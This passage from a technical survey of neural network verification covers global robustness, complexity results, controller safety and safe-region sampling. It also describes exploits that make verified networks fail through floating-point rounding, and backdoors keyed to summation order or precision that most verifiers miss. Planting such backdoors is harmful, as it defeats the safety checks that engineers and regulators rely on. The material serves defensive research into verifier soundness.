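The true maximum is 0.2. Now split on the sign of $d_1 - d_2$. If it is positive or zero, the second neuron's outputs differ by at most $d_1 - d_2$, and the total is at most $2d_1 \leq 0.2$. If it is negative, the first copy's output can't be the larger one, and the total is at most $d_1 + d_2 \leq 0.2$. A single split therefore gives the exact bound and lowers the provable threshold from about 0.57 to about 0.55. (Splitting the second neuron of the first copy into its active and inactive cases would work equally well on a network this small.)

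SABRE proves that an output number changes by at most $\delta$, and doesn't consider classes or confidence. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound. The method is sound but incomplete. Even after SABRE has split on every neuron, the bounds may be too loose, because a split establishes which copy gives the neuron the larger input, but not whether the neuron is active in either copy.

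Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. RaVeN, an existing tool that computes bounds without splitting, solved 115 of them. SABRE solved another 204, while two versions that split individual ReLUs solved another 93 and 98. SABRE's advantage was greatest on ACAS Xu, where it solved 67 additional problems and the ReLU-splitting versions solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10 photographs it did worse, solving 23 while they solved 28 and 31. The deficit came from the smallest radius, 1/256, where it solved 5 problems and they solved 16 each. At 3/256 it solved 8 and they solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on a difference achieves little when the differences are already small.

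SABRE left about 500 problems unsolved. The image problems cover less than the term "global robustness" suggests, because both inputs of a pair must lie in a small box around one photograph, at most 12/256 from it in every pixel. This restriction lets SABRE handle image networks with thousands of neurons. A proof shows that the network's output is steady for all pairs in the box, but it does not cover other photographs.

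### Whether two runs are harder than one

In the TwoSafe paper, Athavale and colleagues write that two-run properties notoriously take more computation to verify, and that local robustness tools handle networks with thousands of neurons while earlier global robustness tools handled only tens. But Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that for ReLU networks, monotonicity, non-interference and a form of fairness are co-NP-complete, exactly as hard to decide as a requirement that a network's output stay within given limits.

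Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that finding a counterexample to a single-run property is NP-complete. Deciding whether the property holds is correspondingly co-NP-complete, where a "no" answer is the one with a short proof. For two runs, the short proof is much the same. It lists which ReLUs are active in each copy of the network, and linear programming then quickly determines whether a pair of inputs matches that list and violates the property.

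To show that monotonicity is as hard as anything in this class, Wurm starts from a 3-SAT formula and builds a network $g$ whose output lies between 0 and 1. If no choice of true and false satisfies the formula, $g$ is 0 on every input, and otherwise it reaches 1 somewhere. One more input $t$, between 0 and 1, and one more neuron give

$$h(z, t) = \text{ReLU}(g(z) - t)$$

If $g$ is always 0, then $h$ is also always 0, so it is monotonic in $t$. If $g(z)$ is some positive number $c$, raising $t$ from 0 to $c$ lowers the output from $c$ to 0, which violates monotonicity. A verifier that could quickly check monotonicity could therefore quickly recognise unsatisfiable formulas. Wurm notes that this result was already known for ReLU networks from research on rules extracted from them.

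Wurm reduces non-interference to a comparison of two networks. Both receive the public input $p$ and two secrets $s$ and $s'$, but one computes $f(p, s)$ and the other computes $f(p, s')$. They agree on every input exactly when $f$ reveals nothing about the secret, so any tool that can check whether two networks are equivalent can check non-interference. But Wurm doubts that exact non-interference is a useful requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will violate it, typically by a margin too small to matter.

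Wurm's theorem is compatible with the experience of tool builders because a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to actual running times. The class describes how the worst case grows with the size of the problem, and multiplying that size by a constant doesn't change the class. Self-composition only doubles the network, so the problem stays in the same class. But if a verifier has to try every combination of active and inactive states for the unstable ReLUs, doubling their number squares the number of combinations, from about a million with 20 ReLUs to about a trillion with 40.

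Much of the practical gap comes from the size of the input region, not the second run. A local robustness query covers a small box, in which most ReLUs are stable. A global one usually covers the whole input space, where far more ReLUs can be either active or inactive. Fukuda and colleagues measured this on a network whose two copies have 2,068 ReLUs in total. When an eighth of the inputs could vary, 17 ReLUs were unstable on average, compared with 406 when all the inputs could vary. Single-run properties become hard for the same reason. Reluplex, for example, timed out on an ACAS Xu property that allowed the intruder to be almost anywhere. Because the usual comparison is between small boxes and whole input spaces, it doesn't show how much difficulty the second run alone adds. Measuring that would require checking a single-run property and a two-run property of the same network on the same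 region.

The theoretical difficulty does increase when a property mixes "for all" with "there exists". Wurm's example is a backdoor, where someone has trained a network to assign a particular class to every image that carries a certain small patch. A network is free of such backdoors if, for every possible patch, some image carries it and still gets another class. This has the same form as the bank's rule that every refused applicant must have a way to get the loan. Wurm proves that detecting backdoors, when patch values come from a finite list, is one level above checking single-run and two-run properties in the hierarchy of complexity classes. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, no method can reduce the problem to a manageable number of robustness checks.

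## What a proof over all inputs says about a deployed network

The proofs described so far are about a mathematical function with exact weights and sums. The network in a car or an aircraft is a program that computes this function approximately, so a property proved for the function may not hold for the program.

### Rounding

Computers usually store a network's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. After each operation, the chip rounds the result to the nearest number the format can represent.

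Rounding can make a running network violate a property that a verifier could correctly prove for the exact function. Suppose we add $2^{24}$ to the bias of the first hidden neuron in the example network and subtract $2^{24}$ from the bias of logit A. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel on the square, so the network is still robust at $(0.9, 0.5)$ for every radius below 0.4. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first hidden neuron at $(0.9, 0.5)$ adds 1.4 to 16,777,216 and gets 16,777,218, so logit A is 2 and the class is A. At $(0.6, 0.35)$, the neuron adds only 0.95 and the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so logit A is 0 and the class is B. The two inputs are 0.3 apart, so the running network is not robust at $(0.9, 0.5)$ for every radius below 0.4.

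Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this also happens on networks nobody has tampered with. They trained small classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to be robust, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory but itself computes in floating point. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just claims that the network is robust there.
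2. Use the verifier to find the image in the permitted box that comes closest to changing the class.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, staying inside the box, until the running network changes its answer.

They tried this attack on 32 images from each data set, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers in the PyTorch software library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Half of the attempts against the Winograd method, which is faster than the others but less accurate, succeeded, compared with an eighth of those against matrix multiplication on a graphics processor.

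The darkened images were borderline by design, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary proof fails. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds leave a safety margin. Such a margin can also be added deliberately, for instance by proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because whoever designs the network can amplify its rounding errors. They built a network with amplified errors for which CROWN also gave wrong results.

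Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much protection a margin gives by attacking a certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. Like Leino and colleagues' method, it certifies an input if the gap between the top logit and every other exceeds $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the gap. On three normally trained networks, Murray's search found no counterexample for any certified test image at the usual radius. Counterexamples did exist around specially constructed images, at radii of about 0.000002 or less.

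Murray then added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the example above. Test accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the radius that the running network classified differently. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on a similarly altered network for clothing photographs and 370 (7.9%) on one for CIFAR-10 photographs. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

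Murray's solution is to require a larger gap:

$$\text{gap} > L\varepsilon + D$$

Here $D$ bounds how far rounding can shift the result at the certified input and every other input within $\varepsilon$. Choosing a larger $L$ instead wouldn't work, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the attacks refuted, takes milliseconds per input, and loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. For a network tested before deployment, more precise measurements of its rounding errors recover most of that loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof. The theory also doesn't cover smooth activation functions such as the logistic function.

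Another approach is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks, omits too many implementation details for this. In the few studies that attempt it, researchers therefore write the network as a program, usually in C, and apply software verifiers. Query languages have also become more precise. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that lets users specify which type of number a query refers to.

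### One input, several runs

Rounding alone doesn't break the rule that each input has one run. A program that always rounds the same way still computes a deterministic function, although one slightly different from the function in the proof. The rule fails when the order of operations can vary.

In the altered example network, the first hidden neuron adds 0.9, 0.5 and 16,777,216, and the order of addition changes the class even though the weights and the input stay the same. If the neuron adds the two inputs first, it gets 1.4 and then 16,777,218, and the network outputs class A. If it starts with the large number, rounding removes 0.9 and then 0.5, and the network outputs class B.

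Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units, which can combine the parts in a different order on different machines or even in different runs. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check that someone else's computer has run a network correctly, also lists scheduling and merging several operations into one as causes of varying results. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation and takes effort. *TAO* instead accepts any result within a calculated tolerance.

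Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether verifiers account for differences in how computers do a network's arithmetic. They hid backdoors in a digit classifier, each controlled by a neuron that detects how the computer does its sums. In the backdoor that is hardest to find, the neuron adds up 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it. Working from left to right gives 512. If the large number comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor. The classifier's accuracy then drops from 98.11% to 0.11%.

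These networks were given to ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN, a predecessor of the competition winner. The first backdoor reacts to how many digits the computer keeps, and the others react to the order in which it adds numbers.

| Backdoor | Set-ups that detected it | Where it became active in use |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 | 1 of 2 precisions |
| Order, easy to detect | 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 environments |
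| Order, harder | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 environments |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 environments |

The environments differed in software library, processor and batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. In one environment, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 turned the easy backdoor off. The hardest backdoor never became active, so failing to detect it had no practical consequence in these tests. The missed precision backdoor is more serious, because switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic is common. All these attacks require someone to supply a malicious network, and they don't show how often an ordinary network's answer changes when its sums are computed in a different order.

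For deployed networks, Szász and colleagues propose a property that covers every output the environment can produce. If $r(x)$ is the set of possible outputs for input $x$, and $Y$ the set of acceptable ones, it reads

$$\text{for all } x \in X, \text{ for all } z \in r(x): \; z \in Y$$

Szász and colleagues prove that ordinary interval bounds are sound for this property if the environment always uses one known order of operations and the verifier follows it exactly. If the order can vary, a verifier has to account for the order that gives the most extreme result. They suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they offer no practical verifier for the general case.

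### Networks that use chance on purpose

*Dropout* is a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to 0. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but some leave it on to see how much the answers vary. Suppose the original example network drops each hidden neuron with probability ½ and, as is usual, doubles the output of those it keeps. At $(0.9, 0.5)$ the hidden neurons output 1.4 and 0.4, so logit A is 3.6, 2.8, 0.8 or 0, depending on which neurons remain. The class is A whenever the first neuron remains, which happens half the time.

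One repair is to treat the random choices as an additional input $s$, often called the seed. The input and the seed together determine the run, so the requirement is again a single-run property:

$$\text{for all } x \in X, \text{ for all } s \in S: \; R(x, s) \in P$$

A verifier can search for an input and a seed that together violate the property, with one case for each combination of dropped neurons. This requirement is strict, because a single violating seed refutes the property. The example network is no longer robust at $(0.9, 0.5)$ for any radius, since dropping the first neuron changes the class at the reference input itself.

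The other repair is to set a limit on the probability of a bad run:

$$\text{for all } x \in X: \; \Pr_s\big[R(x, s) \in P\big] \geq 0.9$$

This property still concerns single inputs, but it is about probabilities over repeated runs rather than the result of one run. At $(0.9, 0.5)$ the probability of class A is 0.5, so this input is a counterexample to "class A with probability at least 0.9". A single run that returns class B doesn't prove this, because the property allows some runs to return class B. If an outsider runs the network ten times and gets class A only five times, that is strong evidence of a violation, since a network that met the requirement would do this badly in only about one in 600 such tests. A verifier that can compute the probabilities exactly doesn't need repeated runs.

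In a sampled language model, the network can be deterministic. It computes a softmax value for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate step draws one at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Softmax values are never zero, so with plain sampling, every answer has some chance of appearing after every prompt. A requirement that no random seed leads to a forbidden answer therefore always fails, unless the sampling step excludes some tokens. Limiting the probability of a forbidden answer makes more sense, but such a limit is hard to verify. The probability of one answer is the product of its tokens' softmax values, but a forbidden category can contain a vast number of answers. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens. Testers can estimate the category's total probability by sampling, but only for the prompts they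 try.

### Altered weights and unexpected inputs

A proof also assumes that the weights in memory are the ones the verifier checked. Radiation or an attacker can change stored numbers. Wurm studies whether any permitted change to the weights could make the network unsafe, and finds this much harder to decide than ordinary verification. In an ordinary query, the weights are constants that multiply unknown inputs, so each combination of active and inactive ReLUs gives a system of linear inequalities. If the weights are unknown too, the query contains products of unknowns. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify, and even if each weight may change only slightly.

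A more ordinary problem is that the proof doesn't cover inputs outside $X$. If $X$ is a box, the system can check whether each input lies inside it and switch to a fallback if not, as it can when confidence is low. This is practical for a controller verified over a wide range of speeds and distances, but much less practical for a classifier verified only in tiny boxes around test images.

### Acceptable answers that lead to a crash

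A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, and a requirement on single inputs may not account for this. Suppose a network controls a car's distance from the car in front, and a verifier proves that the network brakes fully whenever the gap is below 20 metres. If the car is closing in at 20 metres per second and full braking reduces this speed by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to avoid a collision. The network can meet the requirement on every input and still cause a crash by braking too late.

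Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive the requirement from the physics instead. In a simplified version of their car example, let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $B$ the strongest braking. The car can still avoid a collision if

$$p > \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

Suppose that the network chooses an acceleration $a$ every $T$ seconds. While the car keeps closing in, the gap after $T$ seconds is $p - vT - aT^2/2$ and the closing speed is $v + aT$. The choice is safe if the first condition still holds then:

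$$p - vT - \frac{aT^2}{2} > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

Suppose the gap is 61 metres, the closing speed is 20 m/s, the car can brake at 5 m/s², and there is one decision every second. Keeping the speed constant until the next decision is safe, because it leaves a gap of 41 metres and the car needs 40 metres to brake. Accelerating at 1 m/s² is not safe, because it leaves 40.5 metres and the car then needs 44.1.

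If the network chooses a safe acceleration in every state that meets the first condition, a car that starts in such a state stays in one, so it never crashes, however long the journey lasts. The requirement on the network is again a single-run property, and the proof about the physics covers the repeated decisions. Methods that analyze the network and the car together step by step usually guarantee safety only for a limited time, often just seconds.

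These requirements contain squares and products, which standard network verifiers don't accept. Teuber and colleagues' tool approximates these terms with linear pieces, uses a standard verifier to find possible counterexamples, and checks them against the original requirements. For ReLU networks, the method is sound and complete.

They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance, a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. There were eight networks, one for each previous advisory, and each had 270 ReLUs. They assumed that the other aircraft was in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advice. Under these conditions, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and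 the network told the pilot to descend at that rate. Six seconds later, the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. When the other aircraft was not in level flight, a partial search found counterexamples even for the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks.

These verdicts depend on the model of the aircraft. If a real aircraft responds more slowly than the model assumes, an action the proof allows could be unsafe.

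### Measuring the safe share of the inputs

A single bad input makes a single-run property false, so a network with a few violations in a remote part of the input space fails just as one that is unsafe almost everywhere does. A more informative result would give the share of inputs that are safe and where they are. Computing that share exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is probably harder than finding one.

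*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the safe regions by sampling. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 random inputs from a region. It records the region as safe if the network meets the requirement on all of them, and as unsafe if the network meets it on none. Otherwise, it cuts the region in half and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

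Suppose that more than 0.5% of a region is unsafe. Each random input then has a chance below 0.995 of being safe, and the chance that all 3,500 are safe is less than

$$0.995^{3500} \approx 0.000000024$$

Even for 10,000 regions, the chance of making this mistake at least once is below 0.03%. Marzari and colleagues state the guarantee more cautiously, as 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every region recorded as safe is actually safe.

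The table compares some of their results with an exact count, or with an estimate from a million random inputs where counting would take too long.

| Network | Regions recorded as safe | Safe share by ε-ProVe | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network 1 | 335 | 78.5% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact, 234 min) |
| Small test network 2 | 251 | 43.7% | 0.3 s | 44.5% (exact, 196 min) |
| Robot navigation | 545 | 64.7% | 61 s | 67.6% (sampled) |
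| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 27 s | 99.3% (sampled) |

Katz and colleagues refuted Property 2 on almost every ACAS Xu network they tested. Judging by the sample, violations appear to make up less than 1% of the inputs in question for the network in the table. The verdict "violated" is correct but doesn't show how rare the violations are. The million samples estimate their share more closely than ε-ProVe does, but they don't mark out the safe regions, which engineers would need to decide where to retrain the network or use a fallback.

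A guarantee for 99.5% of inputs is much weaker than one for all inputs. If one input in a million in a region is unsafe, 3,500 random samples have a 99.7% chance of including no unsafe input. A controller that makes ten decisions per second on random inputs from this region would violate the requirement about once every 28 hours. An attacker would search for unsafe inputs instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. The 99.5% also measures volume, so a region that fills 0.1% of the input space could contain most of the situations the system encounters.

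A guarantee that some share of inputs is safe is not a single-run property, and neither is a claim about accuracy. Sampling can still reduce the region a complete verifier has to search. For two networks, ε-ProVe recorded the entire input region as safe, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed this with the verifier VeriNet.

### Aircraft braking distance

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. In the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a report on using formal methods as part of the evidence for machine-learning components.

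Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* describes a possible aviation use for a *surrogate*, a network that imitates a slower calculation using less computing power. The network estimates how far an aircraft will roll after touching down, and the system warns the crew to go around if the runway is too short. The dangerous mistake is to approve a landing on such a runway.

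Urban's toy version has 12 ReLUs and six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, each rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The runway length is 2,500. The goal is to prove that the network approves the landing for every input in this range. Bounding each neuron separately shows only that the score for "landing" minus the score for "go around" lies between −6,171 and 5,000. Since the difference could be negative, the analysis raises an alarm.

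The alarm is false, as a case split shows. With this network's weights, the estimated distance is

$$d = 2.278a + 16.663b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two neurons in the last hidden layer (the third always outputs 0). The separate bounds are 1,054 for $a$ and 191 for $b$, which would allow a distance of almost 5,600. If $b$ is 0, however, the distance is at most 2,401. If $b$ is positive, the two neurons can't both be large, because two of the three values that raise $a$ also lower $b$. Substituting the previous layer's formulas then gives a distance below 1,400. Both cases fit within the runway, so the property holds.

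This proof shows that the network always approves the landing, but not that the landing is always safe. If a heavy aircraft at high speed actually needs 2,600 to stop, the network's approval is wrong even though the proof is valid. To rule out dangerous approvals, the requirement would have to be that the network orders a go-around whenever the true braking distance exceeds the runway length. A verifier can check this only if someone supplies a formula for the true distance, or at least a reliable upper bound on it.
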